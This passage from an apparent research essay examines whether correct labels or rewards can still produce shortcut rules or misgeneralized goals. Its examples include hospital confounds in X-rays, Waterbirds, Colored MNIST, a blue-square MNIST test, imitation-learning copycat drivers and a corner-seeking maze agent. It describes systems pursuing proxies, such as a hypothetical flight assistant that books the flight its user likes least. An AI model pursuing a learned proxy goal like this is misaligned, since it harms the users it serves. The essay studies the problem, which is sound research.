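| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network scored higher on images from the hospitals it was trained on when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the label. Its scores on the Indiana images were lower when the hospitals' rates differed than when they were equal, though wide margins of error make the size of that decline uncertain. The gap between the training hospitals and Indiana is statistically clear for all four unbalanced sets and absent for the balanced one.

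The researchers wanted a network that detects pneumonia from the lungs, but the training objective also rewarded recognising the hospital. Pneumonia rates were 9.9 percent at one hospital and 0.1 percent at the other, so the odds of pneumonia were about 110 times higher at the first. Even an ideal radiologist should take the hospital into account if the aim is to predict the labels of these 20,000 patients.

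The labels have problems of their own, because each site made them differently and none made them by examining the patient again.

- **Indiana:** curators read the radiologists' written reports and assigned labels by hand.
- **NIH:** a program with handwritten language rules searched the reports for statements of disease.
- **Mount Sinai:** the researchers labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a simple text classifier on them, which then labelled the rest.

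The Mount Sinai labels were also more liberal, since a report that mentioned pneumonia as a possibility counted as positive. Zech and colleagues give this as one likely reason for the high rate there, along with the fact that most of these patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department. They also point out that an X-ray cannot establish pneumonia without the patient's symptoms. "Pneumonia" in this dataset therefore means roughly that a radiologist's report raised it, with a different threshold at each hospital. A network that recognised the hospital was therefore, to some extent, recognising which labelling method had been used.

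Label faults don't explain the five-set experiment, since each hospital's labelling method was the same in all five sets. The finding that networks exploit which hospital an image came from is therefore solid. But it is weak evidence about what networks learn from true labels, and even weaker evidence that a network will choose a shortcut that training did not favour.

Testing a network at a new hospital can also fail to reveal a medical shortcut. Zech and colleagues mention that in the NIH data, X-rays labelled for a collapsed lung often show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network that relies on the tube could do well at every hospital that treats patients the same way, but miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient who has just arrived in the emergency department.

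### Ink, rulers and snow

Skin cancer classifiers offer a better test, because researchers can add or remove the suspected shortcut without changing the patient's condition. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) gave a melanoma classifier pictures of the same 130 lesions with and without the ink that surgeons use to mark skin. The classifier correctly identified 84.1 percent of the benign moles as benign without ink, but only 45.8 percent with it.

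Drawing next to a mole does not change its diagnosis, so the comparison shows that the ink changed the classifier's answers, whether or not biopsies confirmed the diagnoses. But the comparison covers only the test pictures. For this to be a shortcut learned from true labels, the diagnoses would also have to be correct throughout the training data, and doctors do not normally biopsy moles that look harmless.

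The evidence for the ruler example is weaker. Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, remark that their algorithm seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, and that lesions pictured with rulers were more often malignant in their data. The observation is plausible and comes from people who knew the system, but they made it in a commentary, not in a controlled test.

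The most quoted case is a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies, a shortcut the researchers planted deliberately. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, chose 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They wanted a bad classifier so they could test whether people would notice the fault after seeing which parts of a picture had determined its answer, and most people did. Because there were so few pictures, and snow predicted the label as well as the animal did, the result is weak evidence about what networks do with a reasonable training set.

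### Waterbirds and a missing space

The Waterbirds dataset is also artificial, but larger and more carefully documented. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95 percent of the waterbirds are on water and 95 percent of the landbirds are on land. The set has 4,795 pictures, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56.

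If the labels are right, the bird predicts them every time and the background predicts them 95 percent of the time, so a network should do better by using the bird than by using the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network until it classified every training picture correctly, including those 56. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3 percent, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but its accuracy in the worst group was only 60.0 percent. The network had apparently learned to use the background for most pictures and memorised the exceptions. Its training loss was close to zero, so there was almost no error left for further training to correct.

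They also tried group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which minimises the loss in whichever group currently has the highest loss. It uses the same pictures and labels.

| How long or how tightly they trained | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Until the network fitted every picture | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| With a strong penalty on large network weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
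| For a single pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% |

A score of 86.0 percent means that the network recognised most of these birds on the wrong background. The training method resembles the regret-based methods used in the mazes, which changed the weight of the rare levels without changing the reward.

Some of the labels are wrong, which makes this a weaker example of a network preferring a shortcut although the labels favoured the real feature. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found landbirds labelled as waterbirds, which they attributed to similar species names, and backgrounds that already contained other birds. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, count three mislabelled species. These are very probably the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western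 Wood Pewee, which a species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still puts under "water".

None of the three species is a waterbird under Sagawa and colleagues' stated rule, which lists seabirds such as gulls and terns, and waterfowl such as grebes and mallards. But all three names contain the letters "tern", in "Eastern" or "Western". A program that searched the species names for "tern" without requiring it to be a separate word would produce this error.

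Only three of the 200 species are mislabelled, but I estimate that they supply more than a quarter of the pictures of landbirds on water, which should have taught the network to ignore the water. With the label "waterbird", they taught it the opposite. The training set has about 24 pictures per species, so if these three species are average, they have about 72 pictures, of which 95 percent, or 68, have a water background. The 56 waterbirds on land are 5 percent of all pictures labelled "waterbird", which puts that total near 1,120 and leaves about 3,675 labelled "landbird". Only 5 percent of these, about 184, are on water. Adding the 68 mislabelled pictures gives 252 real landbirds on water, of which roughly 27 percent were labelled "waterbird".

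Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected the labels, removed the pictures with extra birds and retrained an ordinary network, which reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8 percent. They compare this with the published 60 percent, not with a run of their own on the uncorrected data, and the table above shows how much that number depends on training settings. Mislabelled test pictures also account for some of the difference. About 6 percent of the "waterbirds" on land in the test set would be landbirds, and a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on all of them.

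Even so, the corrected network's average accuracy was 94.0 percent, 13 points above its accuracy on the worst group, and group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 89.3 percent. The network still seems to rely on backgrounds after the correction, but much less than the well-known 60 percent figure suggests. The corrected version of Waterbirds is the better one to cite for what networks learn from true labels.

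Group DRO also has limits, because it assumes that the 56 waterbirds on land are typical of all waterbirds on land, a strong assumption for so few pictures. Jo and colleagues changed which minority pictures went into training and which into the test, without adding noise or new kinds of picture, and report that leading robust methods then failed badly. Their own method also accounts for pictures somewhat different from those in each group, and allows for larger differences in smaller groups. The allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so it is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. This method performed much better in their tests. The finding suggests that weighting rare examples more heavily, which worked well on the standard test, may partly teach a network those particular examples.

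### Photographs that nobody arranged

Researchers built the snow and water shortcuts into their datasets. Shortcuts also occur in datasets that weren't designed to contain them, but their labels are harder to verify.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. The network correctly classified at least 99.9 percent of the training pictures in every group. On new pictures, its accuracy averaged 94.8 percent but was 41.1 percent in its worst group. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues mapped the pixels that influenced a similar network's output and found that it used facial features that indicate gender. However, the labels depend on the annotators' judgment, because there is no sharp line between dark blond and light brown. If annotators drew that line differently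 for men and women, gender would predict the label for a reason unrelated to the network.

The Background Challenge measures reliance on backgrounds in ordinary photographs. It uses pictures from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers have long used to train and compare classifiers, sorted into nine broad classes such as dogs and birds. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues list the scores of a standard network:

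| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from another picture of its own class | 89.8% |
| Object with the background removed | 85.6% |
| Object on a random background | 75.6% |

Cutting and pasting lowers accuracy somewhat by itself, so the fair comparison is between own-class and random backgrounds, where accuracy differs by 14.2 percentage points. The network mostly recognised the objects, since guessing among nine classes would get about 11 percent, but a misleading background often changed its answer. Using backgrounds made sense in training because they helped predict the label. For example, a lawn is decent evidence of a dog when the dog is small or blurred.

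Some of ImageNet's labels are also false. *Bugs in the Data* (2022), an expert check of its 269 wildlife classes, found wrong labels on 15.5 percent of pictures in classes for a single species and 9.2 percent in the others. Names caused errors here too. The kit fox is a species, but "kit" also means a young fox, and 92 percent of the pictures labelled "kit fox" show the young of other foxes. Errors like this matter less for the Background Challenge, because a fox of the wrong species still belongs in the same broad class. But they do mean that nobody should assume a large photo collection's labels are true without checking them.

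### Colored MNIST: when the shortcut is the better answer

Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two colours from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, fails the check. It looks like the ideal example because the network ignores the digit. Arjovsky and colleagues made each picture in four steps.

1. Take a digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, and give it a provisional label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for 5 to 9.
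2. Flip that label with a probability of 25 percent. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. Choose a colour that matches the final label, except with a probability of 20 percent in one training set, 10 percent in the other and 90 percent in the test set.
4. Colour the digit red or green accordingly.

Because of the second step, a rule based on shape can be right at most 75 percent of the time on average. A rule based on colour does better in both training sets.

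| Rule | First training set | Second training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A network can't gain accuracy over colour alone by combining it with shape. If the training sets are equally large, colour is right 85 percent of the time overall. Colour is right and shape is wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25 percent of all pictures, while shape is right and colour is wrong in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25 percent. The network should therefore follow colour whenever the two conflict, and use shape only to adjust its confidence.

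The ordinary network scored 87.4 percent in training and 17.1 percent at test. The training score is slightly above 85 percent, the most that any general rule could reach, which suggests that the network had memorised some pictures. The test score is above the 10 percent that a network following only colour would get, so shape still had some influence. On the whole, though, the network learned the rule that best predicted the training labels.

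The case therefore can't show that true labels produce a wrong preference. A quarter of the labels are false if they are meant to give the digit's group. If they are meant to give the final label after flipping, whatever the digit, they are all correct. Either way, colour predicted the labels better than shape did, and the network followed colour. Noisy labels alone would not have had this effect. If 25 percent of the labels had still been flipped but colour had matched them only 60 percent of the time, shape would have been the better predictor.

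Arjovsky and colleagues say openly that the label correlates more strongly with colour than with shape "by construction", so a method that only minimises training error will tend to exploit colour. They built the dataset to test a method that looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across training sets. Colour matches the label 80 percent of the time in one training set and 90 percent in the other, while shape matches it 75 percent of the time in both. Ordinary training pools the two sets and so loses this difference. Their method scored 70.8 percent in training and 66.9 percent at test. The misunderstanding comes from later retellings that leave out the flipped labels.

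The pooled training data does not determine whether colour or shape is the shortcut. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a reversed version, in which colour has the stable relation to the label and the digit has the unstable one. The two versions are identical as abstract problems, so only the person who decides what will change at test time knows which feature a network should follow.

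It is easy to build a version without this flaw. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes one in which a program colours digits at random, then links colour to the label by keeping most of the pictures in which colour and digit group match and few of the others. The paper lists correlations of 90 and 80 percent in training and 10 percent at test, which are what one gets when the label always follows the digit. Shape then predicts every training label, while colour predicts only some, so a network that followed colour would be using a less accurate rule.

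### Labels that follow from a rule

The clearest evidence should come from pictures labelled by a rule, because those labels are correct for every possible picture. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020; a different Shah from the one at DeepMind) used such data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In their simplest datasets, each example is a list of numbers, and several of the numbers each determine the label perfectly. A single threshold on one of these numbers separates the classes, while the others need several thresholds. The trained networks relied on the single-threshold number and ignored the rest.

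They found the same with pictures that had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. One class always combined a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test pictures, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Shuffling the vehicles made almost no difference. So when both features predicted the class perfectly, the networks relied almost entirely on the simpler one.

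This explains much of why shortcuts are so common, but it has the same problem as the line and the gem. The labels fit "0 or 1" exactly as well as "car or truck", so the digit is a shortcut only if someone decided beforehand that the labels were about vehicles.

A small experiment in *MaskTune* avoids this problem because the shortcut sometimes fails in the training data. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues again sorted MNIST digits into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and this time flipped no labels. They put a small blue square in the top left corner of 99 percent of the training pictures of low digits and 1 percent of those of high digits. They tested the network on plain digits and on a reversed set in which every high digit had the square and no low digit did.

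| Rule | Training | Plain digits | Reversed squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the digit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follow the square | 99% | about 50% | 0% |

These are the scores that each rule would get if a network applied it perfectly. The digit rule matches the labels on 1 percent more of the training pictures than the blue-square rule, or about 600 of MNIST's 60,000. Yet Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report that the ordinary network relied only on the blue square. They then hid the parts of each picture that the network had relied on and trained it for one more pass with the same labels. It did far better on both test sets, so the digits were not too hard for it to learn.

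Of these cases, this one comes closest to a shortcut learned from true labels that favoured the real feature. A rule fixed what the labels meant before training began, and several hundred pictures contradicted the shortcut. The rule depends on MNIST's own record of which digit is which, but occasional errors there would not favour the blue square. The evidence comes from one small network trained on one artificial dataset, and the claim that the network relied *only* on the square rests on heat maps, which are rough.

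The size of the preference also matters. A 1 percent advantage puts very little pressure on the network, as it did on the mouse whose cheese was almost always in the corner. A network can also remove that last 1 percent of error by memorising the exceptions, as the Waterbirds network apparently did. Two measurements would make the result much more informative. The network's training accuracy on the 600 exceptions would show whether it ignored or memorised them. Training runs in which the square is right 95, 90 and 80 percent of the time would show how much better the true feature has to be before an ordinary network switches to it.

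## Whether classifiers give a cleaner proof than reinforcement learning

One good example, however small or artificial, would prove that correct feedback can produce a wrong goal. But that same example has to show that the feedback was correct, that the system kept its skills in the new setting, that it used them for a goal its designers did not intend, and that it scored badly there by the original standard. Compared with reinforcement learning, classifiers make it easier to show that the feedback was correct but harder to show that the system had a goal.

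### What labels make easier to check

In a game, whether an action was right depends on what comes later. Judging whether the monster agent should have picked up a shield requires knowing how many steps were left, how heavily training discounted later rewards, and whether monsters come back. A classifier's label concerns a single picture, so a mistake by the designers is easier to find.

Classifiers also avoid the exploration problem. A mouse that walks past the cheese to an empty corner scores zero, which doesn't show where the reward was. When a classifier gets a picture wrong, the training algorithm has the right answer immediately. The blue-square network had a correct label for each of its roughly 600 exceptions on every pass through the data, while the mouse that trained on about 15,000 mazes with moved cheese got a reward only in those where it reached the cheese.

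A rule can also define the labels, so that they are correct for every possible picture, as in the blue-square experiment. We can then count how many more training pictures the true rule labels correctly than the shortcut does.

However, the training objective for many classifiers includes a penalty on large weights as well as a term for matching the labels. This penalty may favour a simple shortcut over a more accurate rule, as it perhaps did in Waterbirds, so a clean experiment would leave it out.

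The games give a cleaner proof in one respect, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated new mazes for every round of training, so their mouse could not succeed by memorising the exceptions. A classifier that repeatedly sees the same 600 pictures can memorise the exceptions, and then score in training as if it had learned the true rule.

### Is a ruler detector pursuing anything?

Shah and colleagues write that spurious correlations in image classification (the links between features and labels that shortcuts exploit) "can be viewed as" goal misgeneralization. Their table of examples lists the skin-lesion classifier's intended goal as "detect tumors" and its misgeneralized goal as "detect rulers". Langosco and colleagues are more reluctant, saying that failures of skill and failures of goal are difficult to separate in supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, they argue, skill roughly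 corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to the reward function.

The corner-seeking mouse can find its way through mazes, a skill that would serve equally well for reaching cheese. A network that had learned only to answer "malignant" whenever it found a ruler would have no obvious separate skill that could have been directed at tumours instead. Finding rulers would be both its skill and its supposed goal. (The real algorithm presumably used the lesion too.)

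Shah and colleagues list the ability in all of their classifier examples as "image feature detection", which is too broad. For the lesion classifier, the ability that matters under their definition is recognising malignant lesions. A network can detect rulers very well without being able to do this. One could test whether the network has the ability by briefly tuning it on pictures in which rulers are equally common beside benign and malignant lesions. If it did not learn to recognise malignant lesions much faster than a network trained from scratch, its original failure would be a capability failure.

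Even if a network passed this test, saying that it has a "goal" would explain very little. Any function is perfect at the task of computing that function, so one can find a goal for every classifier, including an untrained one with random weights. Shah and colleagues guard against this in their main examples by asking for a non-trivial task on which the system scores nearly as well as possible. Detecting rulers is arguably non-trivial, but once we know that the network detects rulers, we can predict all of its answers, and adding that it *pursues* the detection of rulers doesn't let us predict anything more. In contrast, knowing that the mouse is heading for the corner lets us predict its moves in each new maze, which vary with the walls but always end in the same place.

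The formal definition of Langosco and colleagues, which depends on whether a goal or an undirected rule better explains the behaviour, has the same problem. In their grid test, the undirected rules could react only to the kind of square directly ahead, so they explained a long, direct walk to a distant square badly, while a goal consisting of a single square explained it well. A classifier gives one answer per picture, and for any rule that turns pictures into answers, the goal "give the answer this rule gives" fits just as well. The comparison then depends on how likely one thought each explanation was beforehand.

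The mouse's policy is also just a function, from situations to moves, and the mouse has also learned the wrong one. Describing the policy in terms of a goal is still useful, because the goal summarises how the moves fit together.

A system doesn't need to take many steps to have a goal. In an appendix, Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, then books the one with the highest score. It learns the weights from Alice's past bookings. In both training examples, she took a non-stop night flight and rejected flights with a stop.

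| | Price | Stops | Night flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's true weights | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| Weights the assistant learned | 1 | −5 | 2 |

Both sets of weights fit Alice's bookings perfectly, because avoiding stops is enough to account for them. But with the learned weights, the assistant prefers expensive night flights, and in the test example it books the flight she would like least.

The assistant makes a single choice, but its skill and its goal are separate parts. Its skill is searching for the highest total, which works with any weights, and the weights set its goal. The example has the structure an existence proof needs, but Shah and colleagues stipulate that the assistant picks the wrong weights. They show that correct feedback permits a wrong goal, but not that a trained network acquires one.

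True labels also don't make the training data representative. If every ruler in the training set lies beside a malignant lesion, the designers can be at fault for collecting such pictures even if every label is true. Anyone who counts CoinRun's levels as part of the specification should count the pictures too. The blue-square pictures and the mixed corner mazes both avoid this problem by including exceptions in training, so neither has an advantage here.

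### Imitation learning

Imitation learning seems to combine the advantages of classifiers and reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns from recordings of an expert to predict the expert's action in each situation. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the expert's recorded actions as the labels. The trained network then acts by itself over many steps, as a game-playing agent does.

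*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is the standard study of how this goes wrong. Its example is a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

This rule looks good in training because the expert's action rarely changes from one step to the next. If a recording has 1,000 steps and the expert brakes for ten separate stretches, the action changes on only 20 steps, at the start and end of each stretch.

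| Rule | Agreement with the expert's actions | What happens when the network drives |
|---|---|---|
| Brake when something is in the way | 100% | The car brakes |
| Brake when the light is on | 98% | The car never starts to brake |

In the recordings, the expert's braking turns on the light. Once the network is driving, only its own braking can turn it on. The light is off, so the network does not brake, and the light stays off.

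To test whether this happens in practice, de Haan and colleagues used five tasks: MountainCar (in which a car has to get up a hill), a simulated hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were agents they had trained by reinforcement learning. For each task, they trained networks of the same design on two versions of the same recordings. The "confounded" version included the expert's previous action in the input, shown in the Atari games as a small number on the screen, and the "original" version did not.

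In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action. That was nearly as much as one of the two inputs that determined the next action (0.707 bits) and more than the other (0.377 bits).

All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings they had not trained on. The original networks, when acting on their own, approached the expert's score as the number of recordings grew. The confounded networks needed many more recordings to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the confounded network played worse than the original even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

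De Haan and colleagues added the misleading clue themselves, so they also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in which nobody had added one. In that experiment, networks drove in a realistic video game, with or without a record of the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on the expert's recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
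| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The pattern is the same as in Pong, with better prediction and worse driving. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that the confusion is common in realistic settings. That seems too strong to me, because the margins of error on the collisions are very wide and the extra input might have hurt the driving in some other way.

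### Another goal or a malfunction?

The labels in these experiments were true, and the scores in the new setting were low. There was no discount or reward formula to get wrong. But the labels covered only situations the expert had encountered. Like the tree agent, a cloned policy creates new situations by its own behaviour and has no labels for them.

It is much harder to find a goal. A car that keeps driving because its brake light is off is not using its driving skills to get anywhere else. Its goal could be described as "repeat the last action", which it does perfectly, but that is a trivial task. The network also collides more often and needs more interventions, so it does not look like a skilled driver with a different destination.

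I would therefore call this a malfunction, although the published measurements do not completely settle the question. De Haan and colleagues report rewards and prediction losses, and either a malfunction or a wrong goal could produce a low reward. To show a wrong goal, one would have to write a second reward formula before the test and find that the confounded networks score highly on it from many starting points.

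The study does contain some evidence about ability. De Haan and colleagues trained a network with random parts of its input hidden, then tried different selections of inputs in the game and kept the one that scored best. In MountainCar and the hopping robot, this identified the right inputs within tens of episodes. In Pong, it selected the inputs that described the ball and paddles and rejected those that described the printed number. So the recordings contained enough information to learn the task. But this does not show that the failed networks could have done better, because the network was newly trained and the method used game scores that the original training never had.

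Later work mostly looked for fixes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses networks that are given a series of past observations and learn to rely on the expert's previous action. Its method trains only on the recordings, without running the policy. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) encourages the network to attend to all the objects in an image, so that it relies less on a single cue. This improved behavioural cloning, also without further interaction with the environment, though the paper acknowledges that the method does not identify what causes what.

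Both methods still learn from the expert's recorded actions, which fits the view that the labels were not at fault. But neither fix gives us more reason to think the original policy was pursuing a goal. "Copycat" is a good name for a policy that repeats its last action, provided it isn't taken to mean that the policy is trying to copy.

### A reinforcement-learning experiment as clean as labels

Reinforcement learning can come close to the clarity of labels if the experimenters choose the task well. The experiment would need five features.

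1. **A reward that follows from a rule.** A program calculates it for every possible state, in training and at test, and the experimenters publish the program before they train anything.

2. **Nothing else in the objective that could favour the proxy.** There should be no auxiliary loss. If each level contains a single reward, any discount factor between 0 and 1 favours the shortest route to it, so nobody can blame the choice of discount. The time limit has to be long enough for that route.

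3. **A goal registered in advance.** The experimenters write down the intended goal, the proxy they expect and the scores that would count as misgeneralization.

4. **Proof of ability in the network that failed.** After the test, they tune that same network briefly on distinguishing levels and compare it with a new one, as suggested for CoinRun.

5. **Enough distinguishing levels in training.** Following the proxy should lose more reward than agents normally lose through clumsiness. In the earlier numerical example, 1 percent of such levels was too few to separate the corner-seeking mouse from a clumsy one. With 5 percent, going to the corner would cost about 0.05 points.

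The fifth feature makes a failure by the agent more convincing but also less likely. In the corner game, ordinary training failed when 1 percent of the levels had the cheese placed at random and worked at about 10 percent. A failure at 5 percent would be much stronger evidence than one at 1 percent. There may be no percentage at which the agent both fails and loses a noticeable amount of reward. That would suggest that wrong goals survive in this game only when the lost reward barely affects training.

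### The closest published experiment

The corner game of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, in the version with 1 percent distinguishing levels, comes closest to a clean proof of the examples so far. Its reward, discount and time limit were sound, and its training objective had no auxiliary loss like MEDAL-ADR's. The objective did include PPO's usual extra terms, the critic's prediction error and a small bonus for random actions. The critic's term can shape what the network represents, but the critic learns from the same correct rewards, so its term adds no separate incentive to go to the corner.

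The agents with low scores did well under the proxy's own formula, so they had still learned to do something well. But the evidence has three weaknesses. First, there was no tuning test on the failed networks. Networks of the same design learned to find the cheese when they trained only on distinguishing levels, but the failed networks might still have lacked that ability. Second, there was no public prediction. This matters less, because the earlier maze experiment had already shown mice going to the corner, so nobody chose the proxy with hindsight. The third and most important weakness is that agents lost very little reward by pursuing the wrong goal. When distinguishing levels made up 1 percent of training, going to the cheese scored only about 0.01 points more under the objective.

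The blue-square classifier has the same weakness, since its shortcut is also right 99 percent of the time. Its feedback is easier to check than the mouse's, which makes it better evidence that a network can learn the wrong rule from correct feedback. But the corner game better supports the stronger claim that a network can learn the wrong goal, because the mouse finds its way through unfamiliar mazes to a particular place. That is much better evidence of a goal than a wrong answer about a digit.

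An imitation version of the corner game could combine the two. Abdel Sadek and colleagues already have a program that calculates shortest paths in their mazes. With a little more work, it could label every open square with the correct next move towards the cheese, accepting any of the best moves where there are several. A network could learn these labels as a classifier does, from mazes with the cheese in the corner and a known share of exceptions. Training would involve no reward, discount or exploration, and the labels, unlike de Haan and colleagues' recordings, would cover squares that a good expert never visits. If the network then went to an empty corner in new mazes, it would have learned a recognisable goal from labels that anyone could check. The experiment should also need little computing time, since the original runs with ordinary training took about 40 minutes each on a single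 graphics processor.
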